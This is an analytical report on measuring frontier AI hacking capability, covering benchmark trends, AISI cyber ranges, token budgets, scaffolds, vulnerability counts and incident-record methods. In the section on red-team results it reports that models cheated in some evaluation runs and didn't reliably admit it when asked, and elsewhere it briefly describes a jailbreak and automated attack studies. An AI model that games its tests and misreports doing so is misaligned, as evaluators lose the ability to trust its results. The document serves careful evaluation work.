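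An earlier study shows that doubling times carry over from one test to another better than the horizons themselves. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reported a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models of June 2025, while AISI's horizon for about the same time was over an hour. Human timings may explain some of the gap. For one important benchmark, Peters had used the time of the fastest team in a hacking competition. In the discussion of the original study, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), Peters agreed that this could have contributed significantly to the short horizons.

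If a study underestimates every human completion time by the same factor, every horizon shrinks by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same because the whole line just moves down on a logarithmic scale. That may be why studies with horizon estimates that differ tenfold can find roughly similar growth rates. It is also a reason not to combine one study's results for older models with another's for newer ones in a single trend. The doubling time will be wrong too if the factor grows with task length, for example because experts misjudge long tasks more than short ones.

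### Epoch AI's cyber index

Since any one test can saturate, another approach is to combine many. Epoch AI collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and merged them into one index, using a variant of the method behind its general index of AI capabilities. An index of this kind estimates a single score for each model from the tests it took, while allowing for how hard each test is. It can therefore compare models that didn't all take the same ones. These are some of the ingredients:

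| Benchmark | What the model has to do | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions | Share solved on a single attempt |
| CyberGym | Crash programs by using 1,507 known flaws | Share crashed on a single attempt |
| ExploitBench | Exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine | Progress up a ladder of 16 capabilities |
| ExploitGym | Run its own code by using 898 known flaws | Share of flaws exploited on a single attempt |
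| SCONE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in 405 programs that hold cryptocurrency | Share exploited in at least one of eight attempts |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out an attack from start to finish | Share of runs fully completed |

Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, and only one is explicitly about defence. ExploitGym estimates that 60–70% of the software flaws it includes would let an attacker run code at all, so Epoch AI treated 65% as the maximum possible score on that benchmark. It found that any ceiling of 50% or more would have given similar results.

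The index had risen in a straight line since early 2025, so a model's lead in months is how many points it scored above the trend's prediction, divided by the points the trend gains per month. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Neither interval includes zero, which is good evidence that both models beat the earlier trend. The size of Mythos Preview's lead is much less certain, since a lead of 3 months could be little more than a strong release and a lead of 13 months would be extraordinary. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't imply that the models may be equally good, because both leads depend on the same trend line and an error in it would move them together. Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits.

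The index includes AISI's hacking tasks and cyber ranges, so it is not an independent check on AISI. The cyber ranges were among the tests on which Mythos Preview gained most, as was SCONE-Bench, which Anthropic built and ran itself. Large gains on ExploitBench and ExploitGym also contributed to the result, so it doesn't depend on AISI's tests alone.

### How two versions confused the debate

In early May, many people thought that OpenAI had caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software bugs. The article cited AISI's 32-step simulated attack, which GPT-5.5 had completed in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. GPT-5.5 had done better than Mythos Preview on a range of smaller tasks.

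However, Mythos Preview had two versions. Some evaluators had tested an early internal checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its release. On 7 April, Anthropic gave a much stronger version to the companies in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Epoch AI found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. When AISI tested a newer checkpoint, the model completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs, compared with three for GPT-5.5 in the same report.

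Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion. In many of the first comparisons, both models already scored near the top, so a large difference in ability could produce almost no difference in score. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out later, had enough difficult tasks to show the difference in ability.

Anyone comparing models should record the exact checkpoint, the scaffold and the token budget. A public release date doesn't precisely mark when a capability appeared, because a developer may improve a model considerably without changing its name.

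### Testing the sceptics' case

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus points out that Mythos Preview was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general capability. He was responding to METR's software engineering results and did not discuss cyber benchmarks. His observation counts against the claim that Mythos Preview was a leap in AI as a whole. It is still compatible with a jump in hacking ability, because a general index covers many kinds of task and a large gain in one field may barely move it.

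Marcus also objects that METR's headline horizon requires success only half the time, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95%. This is a fair criticism of a 50% horizon, but it applies less to AISI, which used 80% and still ran out of difficult tasks. These tests don't show how the models would do at 99%, but an attacker who can try many targets may not need that much reliability.

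His third point is that much of the recent progress probably came from tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from larger models. The source of the improvement makes little difference to the level of risk, but it does affect the measurement, because a better scaffold could make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. AISI used a simple scaffold, so this is unlikely to explain its result.

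AISLE, an AI security startup, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In reply to a post by the company, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. Epoch AI takes AISLE's claim seriously as evidence that earlier AI models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. It found no unsaturated benchmark for detecting flaws in source code. The surge in published CVEs after Mythos Preview's release may partly reflect the money companies spent on searching.

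AISLE's result has little bearing on exploit development, where the evidence for a jump is strongest. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in mid-2026, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges, which put it four to seven months behind the frontier. If small, cheap models could match Mythos Preview on all cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 should have done better. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing.

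*Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more specific objection to Anthropic's own numbers. Mythos's 72% success rate at producing exploits fell to 4.4% without two bugs that developers had already fixed. A rate that depends so heavily on two bugs is a poor estimate of how the model would do against other software. This weakens the evidence from that test considerably, but not the whole case, because ExploitGym alone covers 898 flaws. Judging the jump on Anthropic's test would also require the previous model's success rate without the same two bugs.

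The sceptics are right that Mythos Preview was not shown to be a leap in everything, and their doubts about vulnerability discovery are reasonable. But I still think it was ahead of the earlier trend in exploit development, by anywhere from a few months to about a year.

### Whether later models continued the break

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview, and reported that it scored only modestly higher on cyber tests. That is roughly in line with the old trend, since a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows by about a third in two months. Mythos 5 kept the earlier gain but showed no sign of a second jump.

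GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, was a larger advance on its predecessor. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The main test in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is FrontierCyber, which sets objectives against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the most difficult group.

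The gains were uneven. On a set of smaller tasks, Astra's average success in vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% to 100%, so these tasks can't measure further improvement. In evasion (avoiding detection), it scored 52%, compared with Sol's 51%.

Two models' results on FrontierCyber are too few to establish a trend, so they can't show a departure from one. CyScenarioBench, which Irregular also runs, comes closer to providing a long enough series because several developers have reported results on it.

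| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI in June that scores from different developers were comparable, though Astra's result came later. Mythos Preview's score is unlikely to be a fluke, because two later models beat it. But Irregular describes only ten scenarios in its test of Astra, and Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark, from two other developers, had scored zero. With so many scores of zero, the benchmark doesn't show a usable trend from before April.

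Even a good series might not yet distinguish a level shift from a slope change. Suppose Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead in April. If growth continued at one doubling every 4.7 months, the leading model in September would still be 7 months ahead of the old trend. If the doubling time had fallen to 2.9 months, the lead would have grown to about 10 months. Both values lie well inside the 3-to-13-month interval for Mythos Preview alone, so evaluators would need more models, or much more precise tests, to tell which had happened.

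Neither of the two main trend studies is recent enough to show whether Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched in September, is above or below the trend. AISI's list of publications in late November 2026 included no cyber time horizons more recent than the summer's, and Epoch AI compiled its index in June, before both Astra and Opus 5.5. Finding out would require a test with the same token budget as before and enough tasks longer than twelve hours that the best models fail some of them.

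## Judging red-team results and vulnerability finds

Cyber ranges partly make up for the shortage of difficult tasks, because one simulated attack can take a human expert 20 hours. They also resemble real break-ins more than short puzzles do, so their results are easy to overinterpret. A red-team result shows that one model, with a certain amount of help, broke into a certain target at least once. Its implications for other targets depend on the test conditions.

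### Conditions to check first

| Condition | What to find out | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Starting access | Did the agent have to get into the network, or did it start inside? | Starting inside leaves out a stage at which many real attacks fail |
| Defenders | Was anyone watching, and did alarms have consequences? | A noisy attack can succeed on an unwatched network |
| Token budget | How much could the agent read and write per attempt? | A low cap can turn a success into a failure |
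| Scaffold | What tools, instructions and memory did the agent have? | Part of the success may belong to the scaffold |
| Safeguards | Were the developer's protections on or off? | With them off, the test measures the model and not what a customer can get from it |
| Attempts | How many runs were there, and how many succeeded? | One success in 50 tries is very different from one in two |

Some of these conditions make an agent look more dangerous than it would be in a real attack, and others make it look less dangerous. We don't know how large these errors are, so we can't assume they cancel out.

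Safeguards are easy to overlook when judging test results. Developers often add classifiers, programs that block dangerous requests, to their public models. AISI has run cyber tests with the classifiers off, which is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but a criminal with an ordinary account would first have to get past the classifiers.

An attack's measured success rate also depends on who judges the responses. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, sent 225 automated attacks to each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to try to get harmful instructions. Another AI model, used as the judge, counted 40% of the attacks on Claude as successful. One of the researchers read those responses and found nothing an attacker could act on. The AI judge had often counted a neatly structured refusal as a successful attack. For GPT-4o,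 the AI judge's success rate was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. The exact rates are uncertain because only one person reviewed the responses and didn't record each decision. Three automated graders using a published rubric agreed that GPT-4o was more vulnerable than Claude.

AISI's ranges avoid this problem because a program checks whether the agent has reached each milestone. But the program can't always detect whether the agent used a permitted route. In AISI's cyber evaluations, the rate of cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), according to The Decoder. AISI also found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked. If the rate on a range were similar, about one run in ten would involve an attempt to cheat, so someone needs to read the records of successful runs before counting them.

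### AISI's two ranges

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small corporate network in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

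| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Full completions, The Last Ones | Full completions, Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 22 of 32 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | high, but below 32 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

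AISI reported on GPT-5.5 twice, with different results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the earlier result, and AISI gave the later one when it reported on the newer Mythos Preview. The results may come from different versions of GPT-5.5, since The Decoder captions the later chart "GPT-5.5-Cyber". The difference between two successes and three is too small to matter much for judging a trend.

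The zeros for Cooling Tower also need careful interpretation. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the simulated network and never had a proper chance to attack the industrial equipment, so AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at such attacks. When the stages of an attack must be completed in order, failure at one stage leaves the later ones untested.

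### How token spending changes the result

AISI found that no model could complete the cyber range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. At the 2.5 million tokens AISI uses for its time horizons, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview would have had the same number of full completions as every other model, zero.

That is about what one would expect from AISI's cyber tasks and METR's programming tasks. Across these, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute and millions on one that takes an hour, and it would use billions on week-long work. A 20-hour attack should therefore need tens of millions.

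In the original test, the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers five models on the same range, including the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Three were still improving at the limit. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the end of its abilities early on, while Mythos Preview levelled off at a high average that was still below 32 steps. More tokens would probably have helped the other three, so the gap between them and Mythos Preview might be smaller at a billion tokens than at 100 million.

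The agents learned whether they had completed the task, which could have helped them, though they got no hints about partial progress. McFadyen and colleagues did not test how much this feedback helped on the cyber tasks. On a set of difficult academic questions, being allowed to try again added 25 percentage points when models knew whether each answer was right, and 9 when they didn't. Attackers often find out whether they have got in, so the feedback isn't unrealistic, but tests with and without it aren't comparable.

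The larger the token budget, the more extra tokens it takes to raise a model's success rate by the same amount. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that each doubling of the budget raised success on narrow tasks by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which is a little over 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. At that rate, the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

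With the models of late 2025, an attempt at 50 million tokens cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular, which worked with AISI on this, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. If ten attempts cost $50 each, the cost per success is about $167 with three successes and $83 with six, so an agent that succeeds twice as often halves the attacker's cost per success. This measure assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker beyond the money spent, which may not be true on a defended network.

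### What ten attempts can establish

Chance could easily explain why one model succeeds in six runs out of ten and another in only three, even though the first success rate is double the second. Together, the 20 runs produced nine successes and eleven failures. If these results were divided at random, ten to each model, there would be 184,756 possible splits, and the first model would get at least six successes in 34,166 of them, or 18.5%. The second model would do so equally often, so even if the models were equally good, one would lead by at least this much 37% of the time.

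This is Fisher's exact test, and the 37% is its two-sided p-value, usually written 0.37. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than chance. Here are some comparisons for The Last Ones:

| Comparison | Completions | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (newer) and GPT-5.5 | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
| Mythos Preview (newer) and Mythos Preview (early) | 6 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 0.37 |
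| Mythos Preview (early) and Opus 4.6 | 3 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| Mythos Preview (newer) and Opus 4.6 | 6 of 10 and 0 of 10 | 0.01 |

Only the last comparison gives good evidence of a difference in completion rates. The third row is perhaps the most surprising, because the first completion of the range was widely reported as a milestone, yet three successes against none could easily happen between two equally capable models. The same is true of Cooling Tower, where the newer Mythos Preview also had three successes and every other model had none.

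A high p-value doesn't show that two models are equally good. Six successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and three in ten with about 7% to 65%. Evaluators would need about 30 runs of each model to tell a 60% success rate from a 30% one. At those rates, the models would succeed 18 and 9 times, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

The early Mythos Preview also averaged six more steps than Opus 4.6. This is better evidence of progress than its three completions against Opus 4.6's none, but how strong it is depends on how much the individual runs varied. On tests with many tasks, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two independent runs solve it, so one lucky run doesn't count as a new capability.

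Another limit is that The Last Ones is a single network. A thousand attempts would give a very precise success rate on that network but wouldn't show how the model would do on one with a different layout and weaknesses. Three attempts on each of ten new networks would be more informative about attacks in general than another 30 attempts on the same one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, concluded that the spring results fit long-term trends rather than showing a sudden jump. It also cites progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming rather than hacking. Results on the range give this view some support, since the best average rose from 11 steps to 16 and then to 22 without a sudden acceleration, although full completions appeared only at the end. But these results can't settle the dispute, because so few models were tested and each had so few runs. The evidence of a jump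 in exploit development comes from larger sets of tasks, including Epoch AI's index.

### Defenders and live networks

AISI's ranges have no active defenders, few of the usual security tools, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI rightly concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks without help once someone has given it access. AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

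Anterola and colleagues treat the range as the best public proxy for the ability to carry out multi-step attacks, but not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. The two can differ widely. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent gets into 10% of the networks it tries, goes unnoticed for long enough in half of those, and takes over 60% of the networks that remain. It would succeed against 3% of its targets. If the takeover rate had risen from 30% to 60%, overall success would have risen only from 1.5% to 3%, but an attacker with 10,000 targets would have gained 150 victims.

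Adding defenders might also change which model performs best. An agent that tries everything quickly can do well on a range without alarms, but on a monitored network, one that does less and attracts less attention would have the advantage. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was far better than its predecessor at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at avoiding detection. A defended range might therefore show a much smaller advance over its predecessor.

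In May 2026, AISI said it was adding active defences to its ranges, but no post on its blog up to 26 October announces results from a range with those defences. Alias Robotics, a security vendor, has built something similar. Its paper *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a "dynamic cyber range" in which a defending AI repairs flaws and closes off routes while another AI attacks. The test is a good idea, but Alias Robotics has an interest in showing that companies need AI defenders, so an independent evaluator should repeat it.

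AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which models looked for unsafe settings in the institute's own live cloud systems. These systems were untidy in ways that simulations aren't. But the models were helping the owner find weaknesses, so the exercise didn't test whether they could get past a security team trying to stop them.

The most useful trial would put AI agents and professional human testers on the same live network, with the same starting access, time limit and rules, while the owner's security team worked as usual. The organisers would record confirmed weaknesses, false reports, alarms and total cost for each side. Companies' comparisons from their own experience are much less rigorous. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year of penetration testing (authorised attempts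 to break in) in under three weeks. How impressive that is depends on how many testers the company usually employs and what they look for.

### How much of the result belongs to the scaffold

Riegler and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out how much of a result comes from the model and how much from the software around it. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine deliberate flaws and gave it to a system built around a very small model with 1.2 billion parameters. The system also used pattern-matching rules, prepared test inputs and a standard tool for detecting memory errors.

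| Set-up, with the same model and target | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 9 |
| Without the handmade parts, counting flawed lines the model pointed out | 2 of 9 |
| Without the handmade parts, counting flaws the model could trigger | 0 of 9 |

Conventional tools did nearly all the work of finding the flaws. In the full system, the researchers could credit the model with only one find, and another part had already found the same thing. Someone who knew only the first result might have wrongly concluded that a tiny model could find every flaw in a program.

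The experiment is small, and Riegler and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They improved the system over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, so its score of nine out of nine doesn't show how well it would do on other programs. An early version scored 100% by reading the answers in the program's comments. They didn't test a larger model, so they can't say whether a frontier model would need the handmade parts. They do show that a single score for a model and its scaffold can be very misleading about the model itself.

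The scaffold also matters with stronger models. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow, which uses a computer to improve the scaffold automatically. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, the same model scored from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. AgentFlow also used an open-weight model to find ten previously unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, all confirmed by the browser's maker. That search ran on 192 specialised processors for a week, so computing power also deserves some of the credit.

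To compare two models fairly, evaluators should test both with each scaffold. These success rates are invented:

| | Simple scaffold | Improved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 30% |
| New model | 40% | 80% |

A report that compared only the old model in the simple scaffold with the new model in the improved one would show a gain of 70 points. The new model alone adds 30 of those points, and the improved scaffold alone adds 20. The remaining 20 appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be attributed to either one alone. A reader would need all four results to work out this breakdown.

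AISI tests models with a simple scaffold, so its comparisons between models are fairer than most, but each result is a lower bound on what the model could do on the same undefended network.

Using identical scaffolds does not remove all uncertainty about how much of a performance gain comes from the model. AISI and Irregular found that newer models made better use of long attempts, but they could not precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. A simple scaffold may also suit one model better than another.

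### Vulnerability finds and the money behind them

Unlike simulation results, flaws found in real software show what models have actually done. Epoch AI counted the high-severity and critical CVEs of 21 notable organisations that used Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the counts to grow further because newly found flaws take a while to appear in the CVE catalogue.

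The chart can't separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the effect of extra funding, because the two arrived together. The apparent sudden jump in the ability to find flaws began in the month Anthropic released the model to its partners. Anthropic also provided up to $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the money going into such searches. The chart also leaves out organisations without access to the model, whose counts would have helped to show what happened without it.

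The following invented example shows why spending matters so much. It gives the number of serious flaws two models would find in the same software.

| Spending | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | 26 |
| $2 million | 34 | 44 |
| $4 million | 50 | 65 |

Suppose a company spent $1 million on the earlier model last year and $4 million on the new one this year, and the number of flaws it found rose from 20 to 65, an increase of 225%. At equal spending, the new model finds only about 30% more. The earlier model would have found 50 flaws with $4 million, so 30 of the 45 extra finds came from the added spending and 15 from the new model. Counting the change of model first attributes even less to the new model, because switching at $1 million adds only 6 finds.

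The comparison should also include the time staff spend checking reports. Suppose two models each find 20 real flaws for the same price, but one produces 180 false alarms and the other 20. At four hours per report, staff would need 800 hours to check the first model's reports and 160 to check the second's. A count of confirmed flaws would show no difference. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage is largely that it produces fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could matter a great deal to a small team, even without a jump in the number of flaws the model can spot.

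The number of high and critical CVEs could also rise because companies rate flaws more severely, even if the total number of CVEs doesn't. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and companies may respond by raising the ratings of some flaws. Epoch AI's figures don't show whether ratings changed this way, but comparing all CVEs with the serious ones would help to find out.

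A company that finds and fixes a flaw in its own software makes its customers safer once they install the patch. A surge of CVEs is therefore evidence about how much effort and ability went into finding flaws, not about attacks.

### What Mozilla, curl and AISLE can prove

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model didn't find any entirely new kinds of flaw. Mozilla knows its own code and has long experience with human researchers, so its judgment is good evidence that the model is highly capable. To show how much of that capability was new, Mozilla would have had to give an earlier model the same code, budget and staff time. Amazon's cloud business said Mythos Preview was better than earlier models, but Epoch AI gives no figures for how much better.

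Mythos Preview found subtle flaws in heavily tested software that years of human effort and ordinary testing had missed. This doesn't show that earlier models would have missed them too. Frontier models from late 2025 had existed for only a few months, and perhaps nobody had run one on that code with a large enough budget.

Results from curl, a widely used library for transferring data, seem to be evidence against a step change. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the tools the project had used before. Those tools reportedly included several AI scanners, and Epoch AI takes the case as a sign that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws.

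That reading is reasonable, but the case is limited evidence for it. If the earlier tools had left only one flaw in the code, even a perfect model could have found only one, and the result, like a score on a saturated test, would not show how capable the model was. The earlier tools also had the advantage of examining the code first. A fair comparison would run both them and the new model on a copy of curl from before any AI scanner had examined it. The case does show that Mythos Preview added little for a project that had already put a lot of work into searching for flaws, but most software has not been searched as thoroughly.

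The low number of false alarms can also mislead. The maintainers were pleased that there weren't many, and four is few for a team to check, but that was four out of five reports. Five reports are too few to estimate the model's error rate, so neither the low count nor the high proportion is much of a guide to other projects.

If AISLE is right about small open models, cheaper models can understand at least some of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, which weakens the argument that those flaws demonstrate a leap. But recognising a flaw in code that a tester has already picked out is easier than finding it unaided. We also don't know how often the same models flag sound code as flawed.

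Suppose a small model flags 90% of flawed functions (short sections of a program) and 20% of sound ones. It would look excellent in a test of only flawed functions. But in a real program with 10,000 functions, five of them flawed, it would catch four or five flaws and raise about 2,000 false alarms. An attacker or defender would have to check more than 400 reports for each real flaw found. Good software around the model might filter out most of the false alarms, as the memory-error tool did in Riegler and colleagues' system, but then the result would be partly due to that software.

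Anthropic has proposed a standard that would help here. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to two of the company's models. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, which consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. On its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, as Riegler and colleagues describe it, a jailbreak scores zero when a public tool can achieve the same result in a similar time with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help.

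To apply that rule to finds in real software, someone would have to run the best older model on the same copy of the code, with the same scaffold and the same budgets for tokens and checking. Only the flaws that the newer model found and the older one missed would count towards a jump. Each model would need several runs, because two runs of the same model can also find different flaws.

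## Compiling an incident record that can be compared over time

Attacks on real organisations are closer to what people fear than the flaws a model finds for a software company, but counts of them are harder to compare. An evaluator can test two models on the same tasks, whereas victims, investigators and reporting rules differ from year to year. A change in any of these can change the count even if attackers behave as before.

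### What to count as one incident

The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2024* (2024) counts ransomware in three ways for the year to August 2024. The agency received 317 reports of ransomware activity, its own team managed 20 resulting incidents, and it considered 13 of those nationally significant. Comparing one year's reports with another year's managed incidents would show a sixteenfold change even if ransomware activity had stayed the same.

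An incident record needs a rule for which attacks to include. One reasonable rule is to include an attack only if someone got into an organisation's systems without permission and the organisation or an investigator confirmed it. This leaves out blocked attempts, fraudulent emails that nobody opened, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a website without getting inside. Those can be counted in separate series. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Cyber Activity Report 2026* (2026) counts 183 public-sector incidents between 2018 and early 2026, combining everything from low-impact denial-of-service attacks to major network compromises. That total is a fair measure of how busy the responders were, but a rise in it could come entirely from the minor cases.

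The definition also has to specify whether each entry is a victim or a campaign. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* (2026) cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that Vapor Panda, a hacking group, used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. That could add one entry to the record or more than 200, though perhaps far fewer than 200 if most of the attacks failed. Shared causes are common even without AI. According to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* (2025), three vulnerabilities accounted for 29 of the NCSC's incidents in a year. The best approach is to give each victim its own row and label it with the campaign or flaw, so that the same record can produce both counts.

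### Severity and denominators

The NCSC sorts incidents into six categories, from a national emergency (Category 1) to a localised incident (Category 6), and calls the top three nationally significant. Insurance Times describes these as attacks that have a serious impact on a large organisation or on government, or that pose a considerable risk to central government or essential services. "Serious" and "considerable" are matters of judgement, so officials may grade similar attacks differently from year to year even if the definition stays the same.

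A record is more useful if it keeps the facts behind each severity grade, such as how many days a service was down, how many people's data the thieves took, and what the recovery cost. Researchers can then grade incidents from every year by the same rules. They can also ask current staff to grade a sample of old cases without telling them the year. If the staff give many more of these cases the highest grades than their predecessors did, the grading standard has changed.

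The denominator is the number of organisations whose incidents would have entered the record. Enrolment in Early Warning, an NCSC service that alerts members to signs of an attack, rose by 52% in the latest year, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Suppose a service like this sent 100 alerts to 1,000 members in one year and 152 alerts to 1,520 members in the next. Alerts would have risen by 52%, but the rate would still be 10 per 100 members. Even the rate can mislead if the new members are less secure than the old ones, so the safest comparison follows the same organisations throughout.

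### Attack dates and disclosure dates

Each entry needs the date of the attack and the date the victim disclosed it. Many victims take weeks to notice an intrusion and longer to report it, so the most recent months are always incomplete. In this invented record, 100 attacks took place in each of July, August and September.

| Month of attack | Known by end of July | Known by end of August | Known by end of September | Known by end of October |
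|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 40 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| August | | 40 | 70 | 90 |
| September | | | 40 | 70 |
| October | | | | 60 |

Victims had reported 60 attacks by the end of October, compared with 40 by the end of each earlier month. If they normally report 40% of attacks within the month, October's total will eventually reach about 150, a 50% rise from 100. A chart of the last column would instead show attacks falling from 100 to 60.

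Counting attacks by disclosure date avoids the incomplete months but makes the jump look smaller. In a normal month, victims would disclose 100 attacks, 40 from that month and 60 from the previous three. In October they disclosed 60 from that month and the usual 60 older ones, so the total rose by only 20%. The rest of the increase would appear in later months' counts, where it might look like a separate surge.

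The estimate of 150 attacks assumes that victims reported at their usual speed. If alarming headlines made them check their systems and report sooner, the 60 reports might be 60% of 100 attacks rather than 40% of 150. The difference should begin to show a month later, because 150 attacks would normally produce about 105 reports by the end of November. Whoever keeps the record should save a dated copy every month, because this check is impossible once later reports overwrite the early figures.

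Publishing official figures adds a further delay. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre released its figures for the first quarter of 2026 on 22 June, almost 12 weeks after the quarter ended. That report, *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), records three "highly significant" incidents, the first of that class since the 2021/22 financial year.

It can also be hard to tell which year's count includes an attack near the end of a reporting year. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover disclosed a major attack on 2 September 2025, two days after the British NCSC's reporting year ended. The agency's 2025 and 2026 reviews both discuss the attack, and readers can't tell from the annual totals which one includes it.

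### What each source misses

| Source | What it counts | What it misses | Interest in the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| National agencies | Attacks that victims report, and cases that staff take on | Victims who stay silent; cases below the agency's threshold | Agencies want organisations to improve their security, and have their own performance to defend |
| Victim surveys | Organisations that say they had an attack | Intrusions that nobody noticed; often, repeat attacks | Small for a statistics office, larger for a company that sells security products |
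| Insurers | Claims and notifications from clients | Uninsured victims; losses too small to claim | Insurers sell cover and set its price |
| Incident response firms | Cases that victims bring to them | Victims who manage alone or can't afford help | Firms sell their services to worried companies |
| Ransomware leak sites | Victims that criminals name in public | Victims who pay quickly; attacks without extortion | Criminals want to look successful |
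| Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers have used | The number of victims; attacks with stolen passwords | Software makers may dislike appearing in them |
| AI incident databases | Known events that involve AI | Attacks in which nobody noticed or disclosed the use of AI | Editors often want more attention for AI risks |

Staffing limits how many cases a response firm can record. A firm that can handle 50 cases a month will record 50 whether 50 victims call or 200. This matters for October 2026, when some firms turned victims away. Counting calls for help would measure the surge better than counting cases, but a victim who calls four firms may be counted four times.

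An insurer's claim count depends on its customers and its terms. According to the government minister's foreword to the 2024 review, businesses with Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protections, are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Some of that difference may arise because careful companies are more likely to get the certificate. An insurer that started to require it might still receive far fewer claims, even if attackers had changed nothing. The number of reports that the insurance broker Marsh collects from its clients can change for similar reasons.

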